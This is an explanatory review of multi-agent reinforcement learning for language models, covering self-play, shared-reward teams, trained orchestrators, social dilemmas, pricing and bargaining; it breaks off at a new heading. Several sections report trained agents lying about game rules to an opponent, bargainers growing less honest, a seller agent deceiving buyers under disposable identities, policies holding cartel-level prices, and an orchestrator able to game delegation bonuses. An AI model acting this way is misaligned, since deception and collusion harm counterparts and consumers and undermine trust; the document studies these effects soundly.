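In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses each move a third of the time wins, draws and loses equally often, so its average score is 0 whatever its opponent does. If it instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always plays paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 per game. A strategy's exploitability is its average loss to the opponent that does best against it, which in this case is 0.25 per game.

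*Student of Games* (2021) describes an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game as perfect defence, because no opponent can beat it on average if the players play each side equally often. However, it may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy scores 0 on average against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper scores +1 every round.

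The guarantee doesn't extend to three players. Suppose each player picks red or blue, and anyone who picks differently from the other two gives each of them a chip. Everyone picking red is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching. The same is true of everyone picking blue. A policy that learned to pick red by playing against copies of itself would lose two chips in every game against two players who pick blue. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several kinds of self-play on two simple multiplayer zero-sum games, and none could reliably avoid a loss against worst-case opponents.

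The guarantee also fails for games that aren't zero-sum, including Hanabi and most competition for customers or money, even when there are only two players. Fictitious play can cycle forever in some of them. Self-play can still work well without a guarantee. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) points out that algorithms based on self-play have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players.

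Even in two-player zero-sum games, a policy is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation only if it reaches an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that in games with hidden information, such as poker, self-play can oscillate and produce players that are easy to exploit. SPIRAL measured its poker players mainly by their win rates against particular models, which cannot show how they would do against an opponent that targeted their weaknesses.

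### Choosing the opponents

The latest copy is the simplest opponent, since developers need to run only one model. Developers can mix in older copies to guard against cycles and forgetting. *FootsiesGym* (2026), which trains agents for a fighting game, uses the latest copy in 80% of games and older ones in the rest. Among the older copies, it more often picks those that tend to beat the current policy.

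Playing against old copies also spends training time on mistakes that the policy has already learned to exploit. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents trained with PPO to play a card game scored 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points higher in three comparisons when they always played the latest copy than when they played earlier ones.

Developers can also train agents against a varied population of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues record how each agent in a group performs against every other and use the results to calculate an equilibrium mixture of those agents. They then train a new agent against opponents drawn from the mixture, add it to the group and repeat. In two games about dividing limited resources, this method greatly outperformed ordinary self-play. However, developers have to store many agents and keep testing them against one another,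 which takes more storage and computation when each agent is a large language model.

Fixed opponents let a policy practise against styles of play that its own copies never use, but the policy can easily overfit to a single opponent. Yuan and colleagues found that an agent trained on noughts and crosses against a fixed expert scored 88.0 when going first, compared with 75.3 after self-play. On a larger version of Hanabi, however, it scored 12.2, compared with 29.8 after self-play. A poker agent trained against a fixed expert scored 0 in all the other games.

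Training only against a copy can also leave a policy unprepared for other opponents. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a language model trained against a frozen copy of itself gained about 27 points over 50 rounds against a simple rule-based player, but lost about 11 against GPT-5.4.

A mixture of copies and fixed opponents may therefore work better than either alone. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several mixtures for a card game with hidden information and tested the resulting agents against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. The agents that played fixed opponents in nearly 60% of their games late in training did best against all four. But they finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents, so a developer who chose an agent by that playoff would have rejected the ones that played best against unfamiliar opponents.

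## Cooperation: what a shared reward teaches a team

Self-play gives copies of one model opposite rewards, but the copies can also share a single reward. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared reward alone can teach a team to divide its work and exchange information, without a leader, roles or a speaking order.

A team of four may beat a single agent just because it makes four attempts. The fairer comparison is best-of-N, in which N agents work separately and the best result counts. If each agent succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of them succeeds with probability

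$1 - (1-p)^N$

If each agent independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.35$, the chance that at least one succeeds is 82% for four agents and 97% for eight, even though no agent helps another. Communication is worth training only if it improves on these figures for the same amount of computation.

### Four copies and a message board

In s³, four copies of one small model share the same weights. Each has its own history and works on its own copy of the task. One tool sends a message to a teammate or to everyone, and another returns the agent's unread messages. Agents never see each other's reasoning or tool results. The prompt includes suggestions for what to send and a note that agents may work alone.

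All the agents work at the same time. When a message arrives, the system adds a notice to the recipient's history, and the recipient decides whether to read the message. The system generates text in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens so that it can add these notices between pieces. An agent that stops without calling a tool becomes idle and generates nothing until the next message arrives. The system gives the agents random names in each episode, so the policy can't learn a habit like "agent_1 always collects the answers".

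The whole team earns

$R = S(1 - 0.25u)$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875, and one that succeeds with all of it earns 0.75. A failed team earns 0 however little it wrote, because charging failures for tokens would reward a struggling team for giving up early.

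Jha and colleagues reward a team for its best outcome rather than for the sum or average of its members' results. A sum would give larger teams a higher reward just for their size. They argue that an average would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then debate until they reach a consensus.

Eight teams attempt each problem, and GRPO's formula turns their rewards into advantages. Every token a team's members write gets the team's advantage, whereas C3 or Shapley values would divide the credit. If one team succeeds with half its allowance, another succeeds with all of it, and the other six fail, the first gets an advantage of +1.90, the second +1.55, and each failed team −0.58. Success therefore affects the advantage far more than using less of the allowance does.

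That changes once the teams can do the task reliably. If all eight succeed, four using 20% of their token allowance and four using 40%, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.90. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for four successes and four failures. The token penalty then determines the whole update, and the policy learns to do the same task with fewer tokens.

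### Sharing four numbers

In the first task, each agent receives a private whole number from 1 to 99, written as a word, and the team must list all four in ascending order. One correct list from any agent is enough. Sorting four numbers is easy, so the agents mostly have to learn to send their own number, read the others and keep track of which number came from whom.

Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, for 200 updates of 256 teams each. They compared the shared reward with two alternatives that used the same number of teams. One trained the model to imitate everything that successful teams wrote. The other still let agents send messages, but rewarded each agent only if its own list was correct.

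On 32 new problems, with six attempts at each, the untrained model succeeded 1.6% of the time. Training raised this to 93% with the shared reward, 35% with imitation and 13% with individual rewards.

At the start, agents mostly sent direct messages, and in over half the teams at least one agent sent nothing. With the shared reward, they switched to broadcasts, repeated them for a while, and then settled on about one each. Over the last 20 updates, teams averaged 4.19 broadcasts and 0.03 direct messages. Agents also learned to send their number before doing anything else. The median length of their first stretch of reasoning fell from at least 700 words to 65, and judging by the published efficiency figures, teams went from using about a third of their allowance to about 3%.

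The training records show why this pattern spread. In the first half of training, teams in which everyone broadcast once succeeded 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed by direct message, even when the problem and the policy were the same. GRPO compares teams that share a problem and a policy, so it reinforced the broadcasts.

The agents based this protocol partly on an example in the prompt, in which an agent broadcasts the number forty-two and asks for the others' assignments. Late in training, 23% of messages still included the example's "Please share your own assignment", and forty-two made up a quarter of all misstated numbers across the three training methods. Through the reward, the agents learned when and how often to use the example. In most of the remaining failures, an agent had received every number but made an error copying them.

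Like the rejection sampling in *Agentopia*, imitation reinforces every message in a successful attempt, even the redundant ones, and uses nothing from failed attempts. In the second half of training, 38% of the failed teams trained by imitation still had an agent that never sent a message. The comparison stops at 200 updates, so imitation may just be slower and might have reached the same performance with more training.

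### Why individually rewarded agents fall silent

Suppose three agents broadcast their numbers and the fourth stays silent. The silent agent has all four numbers and can submit a correct list, while the other three each lack one. Under individual rewards, ignoring the token charge, the silent agent earns 1 and the others earn 0. If the same thing happens in all eight teams, GRPO gives every silent agent an advantage of +1.73 and every agent that broadcast its number −0.58.

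The update therefore favours silence, but silence benefits an agent only while it is rare. If two agents in a team of four stay silent, each lacks the other's number, so nobody can complete the list and all four earn 0. This is a social dilemma because every agent would do better if all of them shared, but sharing a number helps only the sender's teammates. With the shared reward, an agent also gains whenever a teammate answers correctly, so its own interest no longer conflicts with the team's.

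The individually rewarded teams changed as this reasoning predicts. The share of their agents that read their messages before first sending one rose to 48%, while under the shared reward it fell from 20% to 0.4%. In the second half of training, 74% of failed teams had an agent that never sent a message. Late in training, these silent agents answered correctly 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. On the same problem, teams with a silent agent had a success rate about six percentage points lower than teams without one.

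The agents apparently didn't plan this. Silent agents mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their reasoning turns, and in 47% they were planning to send their number. Many had received a message while their own was still unsent. Late in training, 54% of agents whose first turn was interrupted by a message never sent anything, compared with 16% of the rest. An early message also gives the recipient a number, so part of the gap between 5.6% and 1.8% probably reflects which agents heard from teammates first. Even so, the reward did not push the policy to correct these failures to send.

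### Why larger teams are harder

Each agent needs a number from every teammate. If each transfer, meaning that one agent sends a number and another reads and records it correctly, works with probability $q$, then a particular agent in a team of $N$ collects everything with probability

$q^{N-1}$

With $q = 0.9$, that is 0.73 in a team of four and 0.21 in a team of sixteen. The larger team would need each transfer to work about 98% of the time to match the smaller team's 0.73.

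The team has some protection because any member may submit the answer. But the members' chances of success aren't independent, since a number that one agent never sends is missing from everyone else's list. If each agent fails to send its number 10% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, at least one member can complete the list 95% of the time in a team of four and 51% of the time in a team of sixteen.

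Agents in larger teams also have more to keep track of. With four agents, there are eight possible combinations of teammates who have already reported to a given agent, and with sixteen there are 32,768. Because the policy can't learn each case separately, it needs a general rule, such as waiting until every teammate has reported, and it has to learn that rule in teams of four.

Jha and colleagues tested the policy trained with a shared reward in larger teams, without further training. It beat the individually rewarded policy by 85 percentage points with six agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. With sixteen, every method did badly. The paper's claim that teams of eight solve over 25 times as many coordination problems as the strongest alternative is accurate but flattering, because the alternative's success rate had fallen to about 2%.

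### Searching a maze

In the number task, no agent can succeed alone, so there is no best-of-N result to compare with the team's. The second task allows that comparison. Four agents each look for an exit in their own copy of the same branching maze, which has 391 rooms and 27 possible exits. A full search can take 780 moves, which is usually more than one agent can make within its allowance of 8,192 tokens. The episode ends when any agent gets out.

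The larger Qwen3-1.7B first imitated scripted demonstrations in which explorers announced which branch they were taking and reported the ones they had finished. After 50 updates of imitation, it had 200 updates of reinforcement learning on larger mazes. Another copy learned to explore alone from matching demonstrations without messages. Both copies trained on the same problems, with 512 agent runs per update and the same token allowance for each agent.

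| Four agents | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, shared reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Messages, individual rewards | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Trained alone, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |

The communicating team finished 9.4 points ahead of the best of four separate agents. It already led by 3.1 points before reinforcement learning, and the separate agents got slightly worse during training, so the team's own improvement accounts for about half of the final lead. With six agents, the lead was 7.3 points and remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, while the four-agent lead did not.

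With eight agents, the communicating team's lead shrank to 0.5 points, because separate agents were also finding nearly every exit. A single agent from the communicating team did 8.3 points worse than one trained alone. Here, communication let fewer agents reach a similar success rate. Four communicating agents nearly matched six separate ones, and six nearly matched eight.

Removing messages lowered the team's performance by 19 points, which makes messages look twice as valuable as the comparison with solo agents does. The difference comes from how the agents choose their first door. Every agent sees a room's doors in the same order, and agents on the silent team tended to go through the first one together. The agents trained alone spread out almost evenly by chance. Messages helped the communicating team spread out too, and its members overlapped in about half as many rooms as the silent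 team's members did.

False reports were a new source of failure. In 32% of the communicating teams that failed, some agent had read a false report that a branch containing the exit was finished. Teams with such a report succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the others.

### Why individual rewards work in the maze

In the maze, agents trained with individual rewards did as well as agents trained with a shared reward. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of conflict between the agents. Any agent can reach the exit, so when one reports that a branch is empty, the report helps the teammate who reads it earn its own reward.

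That explanation seems incomplete, because only the agent that gets out earns anything, and telling the others where not to look could help one of them get out first. The individually rewarded agents may also have kept cooperating because they learned the habit from the demonstrations and 200 updates were too few to remove it. Agents trained on the demonstrations kept sending the script's two kinds of message, a claim and a report, throughout reinforcement learning.

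The demonstrations also make the maze limited evidence that teams can organise themselves. When the researchers left them out, the communicating team reached only 13.5%, slightly below the 15.1% for the best of four agents trained alone. A shared reward could refine a way of dividing the search that the model had already copied from them, but it didn't produce a useful one from scratch. The number task is better evidence of learned organisation, although the prompt helped there.

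### How far the results go

Jha and colleagues tested two tasks with small models and trained each version once. Their error bars come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. This omission matters little for a gap as wide as 93% to 13%, but a second training run could easily change the size of the maze results.

A separate project by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supports the number-sharing result. Its November post, *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), explains how to train such a team in about five hours on two H200 processors for roughly $50. The task and model are the same as in the s³ experiment, according to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. Average success rose from 6.6% in the first five of 75 updates to 82.3% in the last five, while each team's token use fell from about 13,000 to 8,000.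 The final model solved 26 of 32 new problems. Another run, using Hugging Face's own training library, reached 60.9% on new problems after 50 updates.

The post also compares the trained team with the best of eight attempts by an untrained team. The untrained team succeeded 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens per problem, while the trained team did better in one attempt with 8,000. This shows that training can be a much better use of computation than repeated sampling, but unlike in the maze test, the two sides had not received the same amount of training.

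### An orchestrator that learns to delegate

Jha and colleagues regard designed organisations as fixed guesses about how a team should work, but they didn't test their teams against a team with a leader. The best-known trained leader is the orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot's Kimi team. The orchestrator splits a task into parts, creates subagents and gives each a part to work on in parallel. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and their replies enter the orchestrator's history like any other tool output.

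Freezing the subagents avoids having to divide credit among them and keeps the orchestrator's environment from changing, as it would if they learned too. But the subagents can't learn to write more useful reports. Training starts with small subagents for efficiency and moves to larger ones later.

An orchestrator trained only on final answers may never discover delegation. It can already do some tasks alone, and its early attempts at dividing the work are likely to be clumsy. The report calls this failure "serial collapse". A bonus for creating subagents prevents it, but invites the opposite failure, "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The reward therefore has three parts:

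$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$

Here $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. Creating ten subagents with nothing useful to do would earn the first reward but little of the second.

An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial jobs that are certain to finish. Moonshot limits this by reducing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. The bonuses encourage the orchestrator to try delegation early in training, and by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

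Training also limits the time an attempt may take, measured in what the report calls critical steps:

$\sum_t \left(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\right)$

At stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and subagent $i$ takes $s_{t,i}$. The subagents work in parallel, so only the slowest one counts, and the stage takes $m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}$ critical steps. If the orchestrator takes one step and gives three subagents jobs of 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage takes 31 critical steps. Adding a fourth subagent for a five-step job doesn't change that total, but splitting the longest job between two subagents, with 15 steps each, reduces it to 16. The limit on critical steps thus discourages needless delegation without anyone having to decide how many subagents to use for a task.

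Moonshot added practice tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts didn't tell the model to delegate. Both accuracy and the number of subagents working at once rose gradually during training.

On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its item-level F1, which combines the share of required items it found with the share of its answers that were right, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The company's Kimi announcement describes swarms of up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls. Zhang calls this the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats the scale as a company report that nobody has independently reproduced.

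These gains are not directly comparable with those in the maze. Critical steps measure waiting time, so ten subagents that each take 30 steps in parallel count as 31 critical steps but do 300 steps of work. The gains are also measured against one agent working alone, and a comparison with best-of-N using the same total computation could be less favourable. The time saved may still justify the extra computation for someone who needs an answer quickly.

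Running more subagents at once doesn't necessarily save more time either. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the paper, this is because an orchestrator also has to avoid repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

### A chief agent that hires specialists

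Zarov and colleagues released Avalon-M1 in 2026. It also has a leader, but they trained the whole organisation with one collective advantage. Jha and colleagues, who have a rival method, describe Avalon-M1 as a model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active at a time. A chief agent designs the organisation, hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles and can fire them. The agents exchange messages and files, and any of them can read a teammate's full record.

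This openness makes it harder to tell where an improvement comes from. In s³, a teammate's discovery is useful only if that teammate reports it and someone reads the report. In Avalon-M1, one agent could read everyone's work and use it as extra notes while solving the task almost alone.

The reward also favours large organisations. Avalon-M1 adds up the rewards of all its agents' records and penalises a chief that hires fewer specialists than its budget allows. If every agent in a successful organisation earned 1, a team of eight would total 8 and a team of four would total 4, even if the extra specialists had contributed nothing. The s³ reward would be the same for both teams if they used the same share of their allowances.

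Avalon-M1 was first trained to imitate the records of another model, GLM-5.2, and Jha and colleagues note that its developers did not separate the effect of this imitation from that of reinforcement learning. The developers also did not train a single agent on the same environments. When they gave one agent the same number of tokens for extended reasoning, it achieved about three-fifths of the organisation's gain.

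## Scarce resources, markets and self-interest

Trade falls between a shared reward, which removes conflicts of interest between agents, and a zero-sum game, in which their interests are completely opposed. A baker and a miller both gain if they agree on a price for flour, but the baker wants a lower price and the miller a higher one. When every agent has its own reward, the behavior that training reinforces depends on the rules of the environment: how much there is to share, what each agent can see, how prices form, whether agents meet again, whether reputations last, and whether an agent can run out of money and disappear. Small details can matter, as the savings term in *Agentopia* did.

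### Why training favours defection

The simplest social dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used these rewards, where the first number goes to the player choosing the row:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
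| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$. Defecting therefore earns $1 + q$ more, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Suppose a policy plays four rollouts against a cooperator, cooperating in two and defecting in two. The rewards are 3, 3, 5 and 5, so GRPO gives the cooperative rollouts advantages of −1 and the others +1. Against a defector the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages are the same. If the policy plays a copy of itself and both cooperate with probability $p$, each earns $1 + 3p - p^2$ on average. This average falls from 3 to 1 as $p$ falls from 1 to 0, so every update that follows the advantages lowers both players' average reward.

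When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can earn more than defecting. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against it, always cooperating earns 30 points, while always defecting earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. But a policy can learn to cooperate this way only if its partner already responds to its moves. If the partner ignores past moves, defecting still earns more than cooperating in every round.

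### Ten rounds were not enough

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a multi-agent form of GRPO. Each model played ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against itself, and each player's reward was its own score. The prompt called the two moves A and B to make the game harder to recognise. Every model's average reward began above the level of mutual defection and drifted down to it.

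The paper's main new test, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately receives a different hand (rock, paper or scissors). The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The game reveals the hands and proposals before the next round.

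The best joint plan is for both players to report their hands honestly and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. This produces 100 points a round, or an average of 50 per player, since each wins equally often. If both are greedy and always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points. A greedy player facing a cooperative one averages 52.5, while its partner averages 25. Being greedy therefore raises a player's average by 2.5 points a round and lowers its partner's by 25, however the partner plays.

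The trained agents took the 2.5 points. They reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also learned to lie when trained against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. After about 150 updates, it began to gain at its opponent's expense. It sometimes misstated which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the claim. This was a single run with GPT-5 nano on low reasoning effort, so it is weak evidence of how often such tricks would work on stronger models.

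### Advantage Alignment

One remedy is to reward both players for the sum of their scores, much as s³ gives a team one reward. The resulting agents earned the maximum when they played each other, but greedy agents exploited them easily, so an agent that will play with unfamiliar agents needs to both cooperate and resist exploitation.

Opponent shaping refers to training methods that take account of how the other agent learns. The first, LOLA (2018), included a model of the other agent's next update in its own. Its computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment makes a much cheaper change. It replaces player 1's advantage at step $t$ with

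$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$

Here $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage at the same step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well things have gone for player 1 so far. If they have gone well, the extra term reinforces actions that help the other player, and if they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt that player.

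This works through the other player's learning. The method assumes that the other player tends to choose actions with higher long-run returns, so it will tend to treat player 1 well if doing so raises its own long-run return.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the partner cooperated last round and gave the agent an advantage of +1, the new advantage is −1 + 2 × 0.81 = +0.62, so the update reinforces cooperation. If the partner defected and the agent's past advantage was −1, the new advantage is −1 − 2 × 0.81 = −2.62. Ordinary GRPO would use −1 in both cases.

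Piche and colleagues also had the policy play half its games against earlier versions of itself, to keep it from getting stuck in mutual defection. In the game with moves A and B, it learned tit-for-tat. In a version of the splitting game without messages, it achieved about 86% of the full gains from cooperation, but a single defection could lead it to defect from then on. In Trust-and-Split, it cooperated with itself and with the sum-of-scores agents, and almost always defected against greedy ones.

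The researchers then froze the trained policy and trained new agents against it with ordinary GRPO. The new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave them a higher reward. However, this test used only the six of eight original Trust-and-Split runs that had reached high joint rewards. All the games had two players, so the experiments don't address larger groups, where an agent that punishes a defector may also hurt bystanders.

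### How much there is to share

A shared stock that regrows creates the same dilemma among many agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a resource such as a forest, in which each defector harvests twice as much as each cooperator. If $n_c$ of $n$ agents cooperate, the stock left after harvesting is $S' = S n_c/(2n)$, and it regrows to

$\min(S' + 2S'(1 - S'/k),\ k)$

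where $k$ is the most the land can support. Take ten agents and a full forest of 100 trees. If all cooperate, 50 trees remain and the forest regrows to 100. If five do, it shrinks to about 63, then 42, and eventually to nothing. Solving for a stable stock shows that more than two-thirds must cooperate. Seven cooperators can sustain about 20 trees, and six cannot sustain any. If everyone defects in a full forest, it is gone after one round.

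Episode length matters as much as the size of the stock. A defector gets extra wood immediately, while the loss comes later and falls on everyone. If the episode ends before the forest runs out, the rewards reflect little or none of the damage.

Language models often fail to preserve a shared resource when they haven't been trained for the task. In GovSim, a well-known test in which prompted agents share a renewable resource, most groups failed to preserve it, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

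In *The Energy Society*, each agent uses energy for every token it writes, gains energy by answering questions, and shuts down when it runs out until another agent donates some. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated in the main experiment. When agents were told to maximise the group's total energy, one of the five donated in 29% of its actions. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they gained, and some donors ran out themselves. Shutting down agents that run out can therefore encourage rescues, but rescues aren't always good for the group. Halving the number of questions had mixed effects, and the three smallest models in the self-interested setting still survived every round.

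### How prices form

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks in Fruit Market, a simulated world where each agent is good at growing either apples or bananas but prefers the other. The agents learned to trade, and prices followed supply and demand as economics textbooks predict. When apples and bananas grew in different areas, prices differed between areas, and some agents specialised in carrying fruit from where it was cheap to where it was expensive.

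Trade between the agents depended in large part on the trading rule. Agents broadcast one of nineteen preset offers, and the program completed both sides of the exchange as soon as another agent accepted. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that when agents could only drop fruit and pick it up, they learned not to give any away. Without simultaneous exchange, trade becomes a social dilemma because whoever drops fruit first has no guarantee of getting anything back.

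Shops more often post prices, and there the training partner can matter more than the rule. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO to set prices in a market with two firms, where the cheaper firm wins more customers. They then paired the trained policy with itself:

| Rival during training | Prices between copies afterwards | Response to a rival's price cut |
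|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near the competitive level | None |
| Tit-for-tat | Around the monopoly level | None |
| A firm that keeps undercutting | Around the monopoly level | Matches it, in some runs |

They measured the responses by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's next prices in the copy and the original. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut also charges 1.63. The policies in the last two rows earned the same profits, but only one of them responded to price cuts, a difference that could not be detected from profits alone. Even the policy that responded enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs, and only against large cuts.

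The update rule also affected pricing. It credited these policies with later profits as well as the current period's. When Tran and Yu credited only current profits, a policy trained against the undercutting firm priced close to the competitive level and barely responded to price cuts. None of their ordinary training runs produced a price war long enough to deter the undercutting firm, although such a war would have been profitable. The policies rarely tried one, and GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts.

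Tit-for-tat counts as success in Piche and colleagues' games. If the two players were shops, the same strategy would harm customers, because each shop would retaliate when the other cut its prices, and prices would stay high as they do under a cartel. Designers who want agents to cooperate have to decide who should benefit.

### Price wars and bankruptcy

Competition can also push prices too low. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a year in which five firms sell the same product to 50 consumers. Each firm sets a price and buys stock daily, at $1 per unit. A firm leaves the market permanently if its cash falls below zero. Each consumer looks at a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest.

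When consumers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, and the average price ended at 3.42 times cost. The firms had undercut each other with prices below cost, usually until only one was left, which could then charge any price. With GPT 5.4, 67% of firms went bankrupt. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and their prices settled at 1.94 times cost.

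The crashes were worse when consumers saw more firms. If each consumer sees one of the five firms at random, the cheapest firm gains no extra customers. If each sees three, the cheapest firm is visible to 60% of them, and if each sees all five, it can win every sale, so the reward for undercutting grows. Karten and colleagues tried instructing firms never to sell below cost or follow competitors' price cuts. This worked well when each consumer saw one firm, but when consumers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had the instruction.

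Bankruptcy gives a strong training signal because a firm that exits earns nothing afterwards. But a firm that survives a price war faces no competition for the rest of the episode, so its later profits can reinforce the price cuts that bankrupted its rivals.

### Reputations that a seller can throw away

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* has twelve used-car sellers and twelve buyers. Sellers know each car's quality, but buyers see only a description, a price and the seller's reputation, which is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. One dishonest agent runs several of the sellers under different names and writing styles. It offers only poor cars and describes them as better ones. A poor car is worth $5,000, so a buyer who pays $45,000 for one described as "mint" loses $40,000.

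When a name's reputation falls below 0.3, the dishonest agent drops it and starts a new one at 0.8, so bad reviews do the agent little harm. Dishonest names took less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them out of twelve, and 10% to 17% when there were nine, depending on which model the buyers ran on. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the dishonest names fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use the difference consistently. A designer could make deception less profitable by starting new sellers at a low reputation or charging them to register.

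### Training a model for both markets

Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B to act as a price-stabilising firm in the first market and a sceptical buyer in the second. They used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and fixed copies of the untrained model played the other agents. The reward covered more than the agent's own profit. The buyer's reward, for example, was weighted 0.4 for detecting dishonest sellers, 0.3 for the value of its purchases and 0.3 for the health of the market. As the agent improved, training became harder, with fewer stabilising firms in the first market and more dishonest names in the second.

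Firm survival in the first market rose from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2. Survival among competitors that did not follow the stabilising strategy also rose, from 0% to 68%. They could undercut a firm charging $2 and still cover their costs. In the car market, detection of dishonest sellers rose only from 88% to 92%, although the number of dishonest names had grown from three to about seven.

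The trained model scored 0.79 on the researchers' combined measure of economic alignment, compared with 0.47 before training, 0.72 for the next-best model and 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6. It had trained on the same kinds of outcome that the measure counts, which makes its first place less surprising. The measure rewards stable prices, surviving firms and profit, and its welfare component is the market's survival rate. A cartel could score well on all of these because the measure leaves out what consumers pay. The opponents did not learn during training, so it is unclear whether the price floor would hold against firms that adapted to it.

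### Stronger bargainers, less honest ones

A bargainer with private information can lie about it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate over groceries. In one example, the buyer could get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1, so any price in between benefits both. Each round, both send a message and a price. Once the buyer's price reaches the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two.

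The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side gains, but with five untrained models the opposite happened. When only the seller of a product knew both limits, buyers run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured about 70% of the available gain. The informed side made misleading claims, but it also moved towards the other side's ambitious opening price.

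Next, they trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own share of the gain, using GRPO and a related method, CISPO. Training the buyer while the seller stayed fixed lowered the price by about 0.45 of the gap between the two limits, or 45 cents for the rice. Training the seller raised it by 0.35 of the gap with GRPO and 0.47 with CISPO. With CISPO, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on a typical deal.

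GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully open even to one's own disadvantage). In the conditions used for training, honesty fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. Trained buyers also became slightly more credulous, by 0.11 on a similar scale, when neither side knew the other's limit. This recurred across about ten training runs. The reward does not score trust, and training against one fixed seller may put little pressure on a buyer to become suspicious.

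When the same model played both buyer and seller in training, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Each side pursued its own reward, as in the payoff table, and their combined gain fell by up to 14% of the gain available.

The evidence for deception needs some care because the judge may have marked some hard bargaining as dishonesty. In a published example, the trained model's messages were nearly as bland as the untrained model's, and the main change was in its price demands. The experiments also trained only one small model, with its reasoning switched off. No two agents met again after a negotiation, so an agent could use a misleading claim to raise the price without losing future customers.

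### Winning over an audience

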